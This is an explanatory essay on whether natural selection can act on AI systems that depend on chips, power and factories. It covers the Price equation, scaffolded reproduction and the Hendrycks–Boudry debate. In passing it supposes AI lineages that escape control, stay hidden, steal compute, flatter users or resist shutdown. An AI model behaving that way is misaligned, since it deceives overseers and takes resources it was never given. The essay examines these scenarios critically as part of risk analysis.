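# Whether natural selection applies to AI systems that depend on hardware and supply chains

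## What does natural selection require, and what does an AI system need to keep running?

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because its members differ, pass on their differences, and leave unequal numbers of descendants. Charles Darwin set out the idea in 1859 to explain how organisms come to suit their surroundings. It does not require genes, which Darwin knew nothing about, or even living things, and researchers have applied it to languages, customs and computer programs. Nils Aall Barricelli ran populations of self-reproducing number patterns on a computer at Princeton between 1953 and 1956, as Taylor, Dorin and Korb recount in *Digital Genesis* (2015).

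Developers copy artificial intelligence (AI) systems, modify them and drop the ones that disappoint, and the systems increasingly help to design their successors. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection will act on such systems and favour selfish ones. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that the process looks more like the domestication of animals. AI systems also need chips, electricity and factories that people own and operate, and they cannot currently build these themselves. How much natural selection can shape AI systems under these conditions depends on what selection requires and what an AI system physically is.

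### The conditions for selection

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. His 1980 version has three conditions: the members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, and different variants leave different numbers of offspring. His 1970 version required fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, showed why that requirement is too strong. Suppose tall individuals have more children than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects how many children its members have.

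In his own, more careful summary, Godfrey-Smith proposed that evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates of reproduction and is inherited. Because the variation must cause the difference in reproduction, accidents don't count. If a fire destroys the data centre that happened to host the politer of two models, politeness becomes rarer, but selection did not cause the change. The causal requirement also excludes traits that spread only because they accompany a useful one. If the best programming model also uses a lot of semicolons, semicolon use will spread with it, even though no customer chose the model for that reason.

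The word "rates" matters because one type can spread by reproducing faster than another, even when individuals of both types leave the same number of offspring. In one of Godfrey-Smith's examples, every individual splits into two, but one type does so daily and the other every second day. The first type multiplies by 2 each day and the second by about 1.41, so the first soon makes up nearly the whole population.

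He does not require variation to be random or selection to happen without human choice, though a newcomer might expect both requirements. Selection can work on changes that someone made because they were likely to help, although it may then explain less of the result. The distinction between natural and artificial selection is also not theoretically important in biology. If he did require these things, AI systems would be ruled out from the start, because engineers make most of the changes on purpose and companies choose which models to keep.

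Hendrycks credits Lewontin with the conditions for natural selection and calls them variation, retention and differential fitness. Retention means that each version resembles the one before it. Developers often make a new system by fine-tuning an old one, that is, training it further on a narrower set of examples. The new system keeps most of what the old one had. It can also inherit what the old one learned after its first training, whereas an animal's offspring do not inherit the skills it learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists this kind of inheritance among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms.

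Hendrycks goes further and counts systems trained from scratch as inheriting traits, arguing that developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. But Lewontin's test requires a successor to resemble its own predecessor more than it resembles the rest of the population. If every company uses the same data and published methods, a new model may be no more similar to its predecessor than to a rival's product, and selection then has little heredity to act on for the traits in question.

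In *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*, Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) challenge the standard account by arguing that selection doesn't require reproduction. They simulated two types of unit that never reproduce. The surroundings produce both types, and each unit leaves a lasting trace that makes more of its own type likely to appear. The simulation wipes out all units at regular intervals, but the type with the stronger effect on its surroundings can still win. On this view, selection needs "memory", a stability in the make-up of the population, wherever that stability resides. Papale and colleagues were concerned with the origin of life, but there is a parallel with AI. If a company deleted every copy of a model and kept the data, the code and the customers, it would probably build something similar again. The simulation shows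 that selection without reproduction is possible in principle, but it tracked only existing types and produced no new adaptations.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, separates what selection does to a population from what imperfect inheritance does. Let z be the value of some trait in an individual, and let w be the number of descendants it leaves divided by the average number. Let z′ be the average value of the trait among its descendants. The change in the population's average from one generation to the next is then

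Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E_w(z′ − z)

The first term, the covariance, measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The second is the average difference in the trait between descendants and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of descendants.

In a hypothetical population of 100 copies of AI systems, 40 carry a trait and 60 lack it. If carriers score 1 and the others score 0, the average score equals the trait's share of the population, 0.4. Carriers leave 1.5 copies each on average, and the others leave 1. Each group therefore produces 60 copies, and the trait's share rises from 40% to 50%. In the equation, average output is 1.2 copies, so carriers have a w of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.1. Because every copy is exact, the second term is zero, and the total change equals the covariance, or ten percentage points.

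If redesign removes the trait from one in five of the carriers' 60 successors, 48 still have it, which is 40% of the new population of 120. The carriers' successors score 0.2 lower than their parents on average and make up half of the new population, so the second term is −0.1 and cancels the first. The trait stays at 40% for as long as these rates continue, even though all three of Lewontin's conditions hold and carriers still leave 50% more successors than the others. If redesign removed the trait from one in three successors instead, each carrier would leave only one carrier on average (1.5 × 2/3), and the trait would slowly disappear.

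Redesign can also make a trait more common on its own. Suppose each of the 100 systems leaves one copy, so there is no selection, and engineers add the trait to one in six of the successors that would have lacked it. Ten more systems then have the trait, and its share again rises from 40% to 50%. Someone who saw only the two percentages could not tell this case from the first one. To show that selection changed a population of AI systems, one needs to know which systems descended from which and how the designers altered the copies.

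The equation is a form of bookkeeping that holds whatever the mechanism, and Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* notes that one cannot always feed its output back in to predict the following generation. One also cannot tell from a covariance whether the trait caused the extra copies. The first term is often called the "selection term", where "selection" means unequal reproduction alone, while Lewontin's conditions describe the whole cycle of variation, reproduction and inheritance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* calls the wider usage "capacious", and "natural selection" has that wider sense here.

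### What keeps an AI system running

Many experiments with evolving programs produce a burst of novelty and then stop producing anything new. Taylor and colleagues suspect that, to avoid this, digital worlds need a more principled treatment of energy and matter, among other things. AI systems outside such experiments already depend on physical energy and materials, which are expensive.

A modern AI system is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. The file does nothing until a computer loads it into the memory of accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and runs a question through the weights. A large model does not fit on a single accelerator, so operators link several together. The accelerators sit in a data centre, which supplies power, cooling and network connections. Chips, memory modules, fans and power supplies wear out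 or fail, and technicians replace them. The replacements come from a small number of factories, which rely on specialised machines, purified chemicals and skilled staff in several countries.

These things differ enormously in how quickly people can produce another. The times below are rough and vary with place and supplier.

| What the system needs | Time to get one more |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Minutes |
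| An accelerator | Months, if the factory already exists |
| A replacement part | Days from stock, months if a factory has to make it |
| A data centre | Commonly one to three years |
| A new power plant or large grid connection | Often several years |
| A chip factory | Roughly two to five years, longer if its suppliers must also expand |

The figure for the weights is simple arithmetic. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, makes a file of one terabyte, and a connection of ten gigabits per second carries that in about 13 minutes. Starting another running copy is also quick, provided that suitable accelerators stand idle. If none do, the new file is an archive and no more. Heredity in AI is therefore cheap and fast, while the means of putting a copy to work grow at the pace of heavy industry. (Bacteria face a limit of this kind too, but a bacterium that finds food builds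 its own machinery out of it.)

### Capability and fitness

The number of copies is an ambiguous measure because a copy can be a stored file or a running system. Ten thousand copies on forgotten disks matter less than one set of weights running on ten thousand accelerators. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) avoids this problem by defining a program's fitness as the amount of computing resource that people allocate to its descendants. In biology, fitness usually means the expected number of offspring, so an organism with an even chance of leaving none or ten has a fitness of five. Harris's measure applies this idea to systems whose limiting resource is hardware.

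A system's capability is what it can do, which is different from its fitness, or how much of it there will be. The two often go together, since customers pay for systems that work well, but not always. A company may decide its strongest model is too dangerous to release, while a mediocre free one runs on millions of phones. Hendrycks adds that a product that only appears useful can also win adoption.

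Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, put the contrast as two questions for a regulator: "How capable is this model?" and "Can this system become a lineage?" A lineage is a system together with everything copied or designed from it. To answer the question about lineages, they would have assessors look at five properties:

- whether the system can create new instances of itself
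- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one instance to the next
- whether it has ways of changing them
- whether rewards, sales or the evasion of controls favour some variants
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or the like

The first four restate the conditions for selection in terms an inspector could check. Access to the outside world is an additional condition, and it is important for software that has to find hardware.

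### Three claims, and two scenarios

Writers on AI and evolution often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that the conditions for selection are present, that selection is strong enough to matter, and that it favours traits harmful to people.

The easiest point to grant is that the conditions are present. There are many AI systems, most have recognisable predecessors, and some spread far more than others. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal definition, but they object that Lewontin's criteria can be met to different degrees, and that a process can meet them while selection explains rather little about the outcome.

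The strength of selection depends on the relative size of the two terms in the Price equation and on the number of distinct variants. A million running copies of one weights file are a single variant, so selection cannot act among them. With only a dozen families of models in serious use, a lawsuit or a badly timed launch may do more than any heritable trait to determine which families persist.

Even strong selection need not favour dangerous traits. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) holds that AI is under selection for usefulness to people, which makes it submissive, whereas evolved animals are competitive. This seems right but incomplete. The same work warns that a system selected to please will flatter its users and reinforce their unrealistic beliefs, so selection can favour harmful traits other than selfishness. Harmful traits can also arise without selection. On the instrumental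 convergence argument, which Boudry discusses in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and regards as contested, any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve itself because that helps with almost every goal. A model's resistance to being switched off is therefore not, by itself, evidence of natural selection.

Which traits selection favours depends heavily on who controls the copying. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, describes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and decide which systems to copy. In the ecosystem scenario, systems succeed by spreading in an open environment that no one controls. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domestication and going feral. In either case, a copy needs accelerators. A breeder provides them, but a feral copy would have to rent them, break into them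 or persuade someone to host it.

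## Does dependence on chips, power and factories rule natural selection out?

No AI system can make the accelerators it runs on. One objection to the idea that such systems can evolve is that something unable to reproduce by its own efforts is only manufactured by others. In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book*, the geneticist Bodmer (2022) recalls a meeting at which the biologist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade him that computers would evolve to succeed humans. He thinks this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it.

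Bodmer's own general rule is looser. He writes that any replicating system undergoes natural selection if it can produce heritable variants that differ in their ability to replicate, and the rule does not exclude systems that need outside help to do so. His example of a truly dangerous reproducer is an engineered virus, yet no virus can copy itself without a cell. The stricter requirement therefore fits a narrower claim, that AI cannot replace people while it needs them to build its machines. That claim may well be right, but selection could still shape AI systems that never become independent.

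### Scaffolded reproduction

Biologists already have a category for things that reproduce using machinery outside themselves. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, distinguishes simple, collective and scaffolded reproducers. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, needs food and warmth from its surroundings but contains its own reproductive machinery. A collective reproducer, such as an animal or a honey bee colony, is made up of smaller things that reproduce. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a virus or a gene, depends entirely on outside machinery. Godfrey-Smith counts all three as able to evolve by natural selection, though he admits the boundaries between them are not sharp.

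Retroviruses, such as HIV, are the clearest test of whether dependence on outside machinery rules out natural selection. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2009) describes how the virus enters a cell and causes it to copy the viral genes into the cell's own DNA. The cell later transcribes those genes back into RNA and makes the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, the new particles contain no material from the old one. The parent supplies only the pattern, but small variations still pass on reliably, and retroviruses clearly evolve.

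To copy an AI system, one computer reads the weights and another writes the same numbers to its own disk, so no material passes from the old copy to the new. The philosopher James Griesemer would not have counted this as reproduction, because he required offspring to be made from parts of their parents and to develop the capacity to reproduce in turn. Godfrey-Smith replied that requiring shared material would exclude retroviruses. Griesemer (2013) responded in *Scaffolded Development*, where he still treated heredity and development as entwined. For the narrower question of whether selection can act, the retrovirus example seems to show that parents and offspring need not share material.

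*Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* calls viruses "digital devices" because they need only the information in their genomes to propagate and evolve. They don't need the unbroken physical chain of descent that connects every living cell to the common ancestor of all cellular life. An AI system stored on a disk doesn't need such a chain either, and someone could start it again after years in which no copy ran.

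Dependence also comes in degrees. *The evolutionary ecology of molecular replicators* notes that the herpes virus carries the instructions for a protein that copies its DNA, although the cell provides the raw materials. An AI agent that could find a server and transfer its own weights would likewise do part of the copying, while people still supplied the server. Dependence does not make evolution slow, either. In *Darwin’s LLMs*, the blogger bturtel uses viruses to answer the same objection about self-sufficiency and points out that they evolve faster than most cellular life.

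A product of one lineage can become a lineage of its own, so natural selection is not ruled out for AI just because it is a human product rather than a separate creature like a virus. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, gives the example of transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish. Each began as the cells of a single animal, which escaped the controls of its body and spread to other animals. The tumours have since accumulated mutations and undergone selection over many generations.

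### Which AI populations could evolve?

Godfrey-Smith applies the conditions for selection to genes, organisms, artefacts and ideas, and treats the importance of the resulting evolution as a separate question. AI includes several candidate populations, some of which meet the conditions much better than others.

| Candidate | Variation | Inheritance | Differences in reproduction | Fit to the conditions |
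|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights files | Many fine-tuned variants, few base models | Exact in copies, strong in fine-tuned versions | Very large | Good |
| Agents with their prompts and tools | Very high | Good if someone saves and copies the set-up, otherwise absent | Large, though many agents last only minutes | Good to poor |
| Model families | About a dozen in serious use | Partial, since rivals share data and methods | Large in hardware, small in number of branches | Moderate |
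| Firms | High | Weak | Firms mostly grow instead of reproducing | Poor |
| Chip designs | Low | Strong from one generation to the next | Large in units made | Moderate, and slow |

Weights files fit natural selection best. bturtel notes that downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, range from none to millions per model. Developers modify the popular models and publish the results, which other developers modify again.

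It is harder to say how many individuals the running copies of one file make up. The biologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that all the genetically identical dandelions descended from one seed are a single scattered individual, like a large tree without a trunk. By that reasoning, a million copies of a model are one individual that has grown. Godfrey-Smith rejects the argument because it would imply that bacteria do not reproduce when they divide, even while one strain displaces another. The choice between these views makes little difference for AI, since identical copies are a single variant under both. The file resembles the single cell from which an animal grows, because one small change to it affects everything that develops from it.

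Model families raise a different difficulty, because it is unclear whether a model has reproduced when its company replaces it with a new version. Godfrey-Smith contrasts reproduction with metamorphosis, in which a caterpillar can turn into only one butterfly. If nothing can leave more than one successor, fitness differences can arise only when some lines die out, and the population shrinks. Rainey describes current large language models as a case of persistence without descent, in which makers retrain and update the systems and improvements accumulate, but the systems do not reproduce independently. This seems right for a product that one company updates in place. It fits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download them and a single release may have thousands of modified descendants.

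An agent here is a model together with its instructions, memory and tools. Developers can change these parts within minutes, so agents vary more than anything else in the table. Inheritance is weak, however, because most of what an agent learns during a task disappears when the task ends, unless someone saves its notes or uses the record for training. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that one "system" may consist of dozens of models that start on demand, do a brief job and stop, with no lasting entity behind them. Drexler concludes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. That describes much of current practice, but a developer can also save and copy a whole agent. Müller and colleagues accordingly define evolvable AI broadly enough to include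 components, learning rules and the conditions of deployment.

Firms compete and differ from one another, but Rainey points out that they do not ordinarily reproduce. A successful firm grows, and its former employees may start others that resemble it only loosely. He suggests that AI could change this if a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge came in a portable system that someone could install elsewhere with new staff. The closest existing equivalent is probably a restaurant franchise, whose manual lets a new branch operate like the old ones.

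Chip designs inherit a great deal from their predecessors, and manufacturers make far more chips from the good designs. But there are few designs, and a new generation takes a year or more. Chips matter more as part of the environment in which models compete than as things that evolve themselves. A type of model that runs efficiently on the chips people already own costs less to use than an equally good one that does not.

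Traits may also pass between models that are not copies of each other. bturtel describes experiments by Anthropic researchers in which a "teacher" model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. This may therefore be a second way for models with the same base model to inherit traits, but the experiments do not show that a trait can pass to any model trained on the same text.

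### Whoever allocates hardware sets fitness

A virus spreads by getting into cells, which then make more of it. An AI system spreads when someone gives it computing time, or when it takes some. If one measures fitness in computing resources, as Harris does, the people who assign accelerators decide the fitness of everything that runs on them. Whether their decisions count as natural selection is a separate dispute, but the effect on a lineage is the same. It can gain hardware in four ways:

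- **By being useful.** A company moves accelerators to the model that its customers use most. This favours competence, or the appearance of it.
- **By paying.** An agent that earned money could rent computers from a cloud provider, which might not know or care what runs on them. This would favour systems that earn more than they cost to run.
- **By persuading.** In August 2025 OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many of them complained. Some had grown attached to its manner. No one needs to suppose that the model was campaigning for itself, since a trait that makes users protest will help to keep a model running in any case.
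- **By stealing.** Criminals already infect other people's computers with programs that mine cryptocurrency. A large AI model is harder to hide, because it needs several linked accelerators and a good deal of electricity.

These ways of obtaining hardware reward different traits. A system that obtains it by being useful does best if it serves its users, while one that steals it does best if no one notices. We therefore can't predict much about what selection will favour from AI's dependence on hardware unless we know how systems obtain it.

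The hardware depends on a few companies. As of 2026, ASML in the Netherlands makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it ships only several dozen a year. TSMC in Taiwan makes roughly nine in ten of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating in accelerators. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. If any of these companies stopped work, growth in computing power would slow sharply, regardless of advances in AI research.

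Power is another limit. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts. One gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor, could therefore run at most about 600,000 accelerators, and in practice fewer, because cooling and other equipment also need power. An operator with chips but no grid connection cannot use them.

ASML and TSMC strongly influence how much hardware there is, but they do not usually decide which weights run on it. AI companies and cloud providers decide that, and they can change their choices quickly. A government that restricts chip exports can deprive all of a country's models of hardware, regardless of quality, so the restriction need not favour any heritable trait. Concentrated manufacturing therefore lets a few people slow AI down, but it does not give them fine control over how AI evolves.

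### An example with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose that the world has 100,000 accelerators and that no one can make any more. A new variant runs on 1,000 of them, or 1%, and an older type runs on the rest. In each round of allocation, operators give the new variant 10% more hardware for each accelerator it already has than they give the older type. If p is the variant's share before a round, its share afterwards is

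p′ = 1.1p / (1 + 0.1p)

The denominator keeps the total at 100%. It is easier to follow the ratio of the two types, which starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. To reach half the stock, the ratio has to grow 99-fold, and this takes

ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48 rounds

The variant's share of the accelerators grows slowly at first and is only about 9% after 24 rounds. It reaches half after another 24 rounds and 99% after 48 more.

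How long this takes depends on the length of a round. Operators who reassign software every day would complete 48 rounds in about seven weeks. If the variant could spread only through yearly hardware purchases, the same change would take 48 years, assuming operators reallocate all their machines every year. If they replaced only a fifth of their machines each year, and the variant had its advantage only among the replacements, the change would take more than two centuries. No AI product keeps a 10% advantage for nearly that long, and engineers would have redesigned the whole field many times by then.

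The daily figure applies to weights, because existing accelerators can run new software. The yearly figure applies to things that cannot change without new equipment, such as chip designs or the bodies of robots. Selection among models can therefore be fast even when factories are slow, although slow factories do limit how many models can run at once. If each copy of a large model occupies 64 accelerators, 100,000 accelerators can run about 1,560 copies.

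Selection in this example changes only the shares. The total number of accelerators is fixed, so the older type falls from 99,000 to about 50,000 as the newer type gains. If chip production had instead multiplied the total by five over the same 48 rounds, the older type would have about 250,000 accelerators, more than twice as many as it started with, even though its share would still have fallen by half. The Price equation leaves out this growth because it divides each variant's output by the average. Selection therefore helps predict which kinds of AI there will be, but predicting the total amount requires looking at factories and power stations.

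The smooth curve also poorly describes an industry with a few large operators. A company can replace an old model across its whole fleet in a day rather than over 48 rounds. The change then comes from a single decision, which may have little to do with a steady 10% advantage.

### Would a dependent system spare its host?

Selection might keep AI from harming human industry if AI cannot survive without it. Boudry notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. bturtel expects that AI which escaped while it still depended on people would do best by staying hidden and nudging them to build more computers, and wonders whether this nudging has already begun. Companies' heavy spending on data centres is not evidence that it has, because the hope of profit is enough to explain the spending.

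The biological argument rests on a trade-off between how fast a parasite spreads and how long its host survives. In the simplest model, the number of new infections each infection causes is its daily rate of spread multiplied by the number of days it lasts. A mild strain that infects one new host every five days and lasts 20 days causes 4 new infections. A harsher strain that copies itself more might infect three new hosts every five days but last only 10 days, which gives 6. A very severe strain that infects one new host a day but kills its host in three days causes 3, so the middle strain spreads best. A hidden AI program would face a similar trade-off, since one that used all of a server's capacity could do more for a while but would lose the server when the owner noticed.

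Selection in this model therefore favors a moderate level of harm, which may still be terrible for the host. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of infected rabbits. Milder strains soon replaced it, but the most common of them still killed well over half.

Restraint also fails when several strains share a host. A strain that spares the host grows slowly, while its faster rivals also benefit from the host's longer life. Many AI lineages sharing one electricity grid or financial system could be in the same position. Each would gain from taking a little more, although all would suffer if the system failed.

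Parasites rarely wipe out a host population, often because the survivors become too scattered to infect one another and the epidemic fades out. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, which attacks the skin of amphibians, can escape this limit because it infects many species, and some of them, such as the American bullfrog, carry it without much harm. It can therefore wipe out a rare frog and persist in other species nearby. In 2019 the ecologist Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in *Science* that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, including 90 that are extinct or presumed so. Other researchers have questioned how well the records support those totals, but no one doubts that the losses are severe.

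An AI lineage that could move between companies or countries might survive the ruin of any one of them in the same way. The comparison is weaker for the world as a whole, because there is no second chip industry to move to. A worse problem for the reassuring argument is that the "host" of AI systems is only part of humanity: the people who run mines, factories, power stations and data centres, and those who feed and supply them. Many other people could be harmed without any effect on the supply of accelerators.

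Selection has no foresight. It favours whatever has spread so far, and a lineage that destroys its host suffers only after the host is dead. An AI system that can plan might predict that damaging a chip factory would leave it without spare parts, and hold back. But a system that spares people only because it needs them has a reason to prepare for the day when it does not. Foresight therefore makes restraint more likely in the short run but less dependable in the long run. Boudry doesn't count on parasites to spare their hosts either, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

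### Could humans and AI become one evolutionary individual?

Dependence may also end in a merger. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that began living inside another microbe more than a billion years ago. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, ask whether growing interdependence could join humans and AI in a similar way. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes the future they imagine, in which humans would provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the hub for information.

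For this, the pair would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its organisation as a unit, as the same institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains. Close cooperation is not enough. Children inherit traits from their parents, but if each child received an AI system at random, a combination of person and AI that worked well would break up in every generation, and selection could not build on it.

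Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes a simple rule that would keep the combination of human and AI together across generations. The law would require everyone to have an AI device, and parents would have its contents, including whatever the algorithms had learned from them, copied to a new device for each child. Children would then inherit the AI part of the combination without any change to human genes. Rainey notes that families already do something like this when they hand down phones with the apps and subscriptions still on them.

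He cites an experiment on bacteria to support the idea that outsiders can impose inheritance on a partnership. Researchers put equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and the other green, into 60 small wells, so that each well looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using samples of about 100 cells. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to yellow, both strains persisted, because selection on whole communities overcame the green strain's advantage within them.

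The experiment shows that a rule imposed from outside can make a pair behave as a unit of selection. Rainey predicts that the partners would later evolve ways of staying together without the rule, and cites mathematical models in which this happens. The bacteria in the experiment had not evolved this ability, and they stayed yellow because researchers kept selecting them.

Time is a more serious difficulty for the human case. If a human generation lasts 25 years, a pairing whose members had 10% more children than others would need about 1,200 years to grow from 1% of the population to half. But AI developers replace their systems every few months, and a child would have little use for a parent's 30-year-old model. Many people also use the same few models online, so their pairings differ mainly in settings and stored conversations.

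Rainey's 2026 paper considers other arrangements. AI systems that never reproduce could still alter human evolution by influencing whom people meet and how they live, but the human–AI pair would have no descendants of its own. AI lineages that reproduced independently could form partnerships with people, as algae and fungi do in lichens, though the partners' interests might conflict. If portable AI systems let firms leave descendants that resembled them, competition could act on the combination of firm and AI over years, rather than the centuries it would take with families.

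Parts that join a larger individual usually lose some of their independence. Mitochondria, for example, lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the same position, since selection acting on the combined individual would not depend on which partner had made the other. Hochberg is less worried and says that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier mergers also produced more complex and stable forms of life. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even a true evolutionary individual made of humans and AI would need further organisation before it counted as a single mind.

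One sign of how far such a merger has gone is whether the parts can still leave. *Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* distinguishes partners who share an interest only while they stay together from those who can no longer withdraw. A mitochondrion cannot leave its cell. AI systems cannot leave human industry either, but most people could still give up AI, with some loss. In the firms Rainey describes, people's freedom to give up AI might shrink without any change in human biology, because the firms would tend to hire and keep those who followed the AI's routines.

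## Is it natural selection when people decide which AI systems are copied?

For now, people do nearly all the copying of AI systems. Companies decide which models to release and how much hardware each one gets, and customers decide which ones to pay for. Hendrycks and his critics disagree about whether natural selection can work through these choices and favour traits that none of these people wanted.

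### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this he concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

On the first premise, Hendrycks treats it as certain that selection is present and leaves open how intense it will be. He expects it to be intense if systems adapt quickly and differ widely, and if their owners compete hard. In his illustrative story, companies check their AI's work carefully at first, then stop after months without a correction. Some give their systems looser rules. An AI told "don't break the law" competes with one told, in effect, "don't get caught", and the second has more options. The companies that use the second AI grow, and others imitate them or lose business.

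People make every choice about which AI systems are copied, but Hendrycks argues in an appendix that they often have little freedom, since a developer who picks a safer but weaker system falls behind a rival who does not. Developers' choices therefore reflect competition more than their own values. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development" already proceeds by natural selection.

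For the second premise, he defines selfish behaviour as behaviour, intentional or not, that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others. For example, a company is more likely to keep using an AI system if switching it off would be costly because the company's operations depend on it, whether or not the system has any goal of surviving.

He also doubts that the mechanisms behind cooperation in animals would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and a far more capable AI might gain little from human help. Kin selection favours helping a relative when

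rB > C

where r is the relatedness of the two, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. Two copies of one model have a relatedness of 1, while a model and a person have a relatedness of essentially zero. If kin selection acted on AI systems, it would favour those that help their own copies.

Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly, however. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless as selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. A combine harvester would also meet that definition. His conclusion could therefore be true of AI systems that displace workers but don't resist human control, and evidence that successful systems displace workers would not be evidence that they resist control.

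### What would a model of the argument have to include?

The economist Tyler Cowen objected that the claim needs a model, and that people choose which AI systems survive. These objections are connected, because any model would have to include how often people notice an unwanted trait and what they do about it.

A very simple one is enough to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that a trait nobody wants makes a system better at its work, so that carriers that stay in use leave 1 + b copies for every copy that other systems leave. In each generation, developers detect the trait in a fraction q of its carriers and withdraw them. The trait spreads if

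(1 − q)(1 + b) > 1, or equivalently q < b / (1 + b)

If the trait gives a 10% advantage, developers must catch just over 9% of carriers in each generation to make it decline. If it gives a 50% advantage, they must catch more than a third.

The outcome also depends on how many developers test for the trait. Suppose that only half of them do, that they detect it in 15% of their systems that carry it, and that all developers copy freely from one another. The overall detection rate is then 7.5%, and a trait with a 10% advantage still spreads, though slowly. Hendrycks fears this situation when he writes that some people will build selfish systems even if others refuse to.

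He expects competition to raise b and lower q. His critics expect customers to dislike disobedient products. That could make b negative, in which case the trait would decline even if no one tested for it. Neither side has measured these quantities. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a fuller formal model, in which AI lineages have heritable probabilities of acting in an aligned or a self-directed way. It acknowledges that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may in practice mediate selection, and that its main parameters are hard to estimate. It therefore meets Cowen's demand for a model better than it answers his point about human choice.

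### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection will occur, but then predicts its results from what blind selection did to lions, cuckoos and parasites. Dog breeding also meets the minimal definition, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals. People often kill a dog that attacks them, or prevent it from breeding, so aggression lowers its fitness.

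They describe the difference using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a "Darwinian space", in which evolving populations are placed along several dimensions and clear cases of Darwinian evolution shade gradually into marginal ones. The table compares clear cases with current AI development.

| Dimension | Clear Darwinian case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for copied weights, partial for new models |
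| Supply of variation | Plentiful, mostly small differences | Many fine-tuned variants, few base models |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes have small effects on success | Uncertain, and engineers can make large jumps |
| Dependence of success on the variant's own features | Strong | Mixed, since brand and timing also matter |
| Reproductive specialisation | Only certain cells produce offspring | Strong, since developers copy the weights file |
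| Route of inheritance | From parents to offspring | Much borrowing between rivals |
| Role of intelligence | None | Large in both variation and selection |

Boudry and Friederich consider the role of intelligence the most important of these. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used it to argue that human culture has become less Darwinian as people have learned to direct it. In AI, engineers propose changes they expect to work and then choose among the results. Boudry and Friederich argue that the choosing matters more, because a breeder who wants docile animals can get them even if every mutation is random.

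They also argue that natural selection "loses traction" when rivals share improvements, because the lines of descent become tangled. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that Müller and colleagues see such borrowing as a way for AI to evolve faster. Bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria evolved, and a language model might similarly find and incorporate code it needed. These views are compatible, because borrowing makes a model's success a poor guide to the future of its lineage but helps the borrowed code spread.

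In biology, the usual test of domestication is whether people control reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, since most choose their own mates. AI systems seem to meet it better, because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw. But domesticated animals and AI systems can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill.

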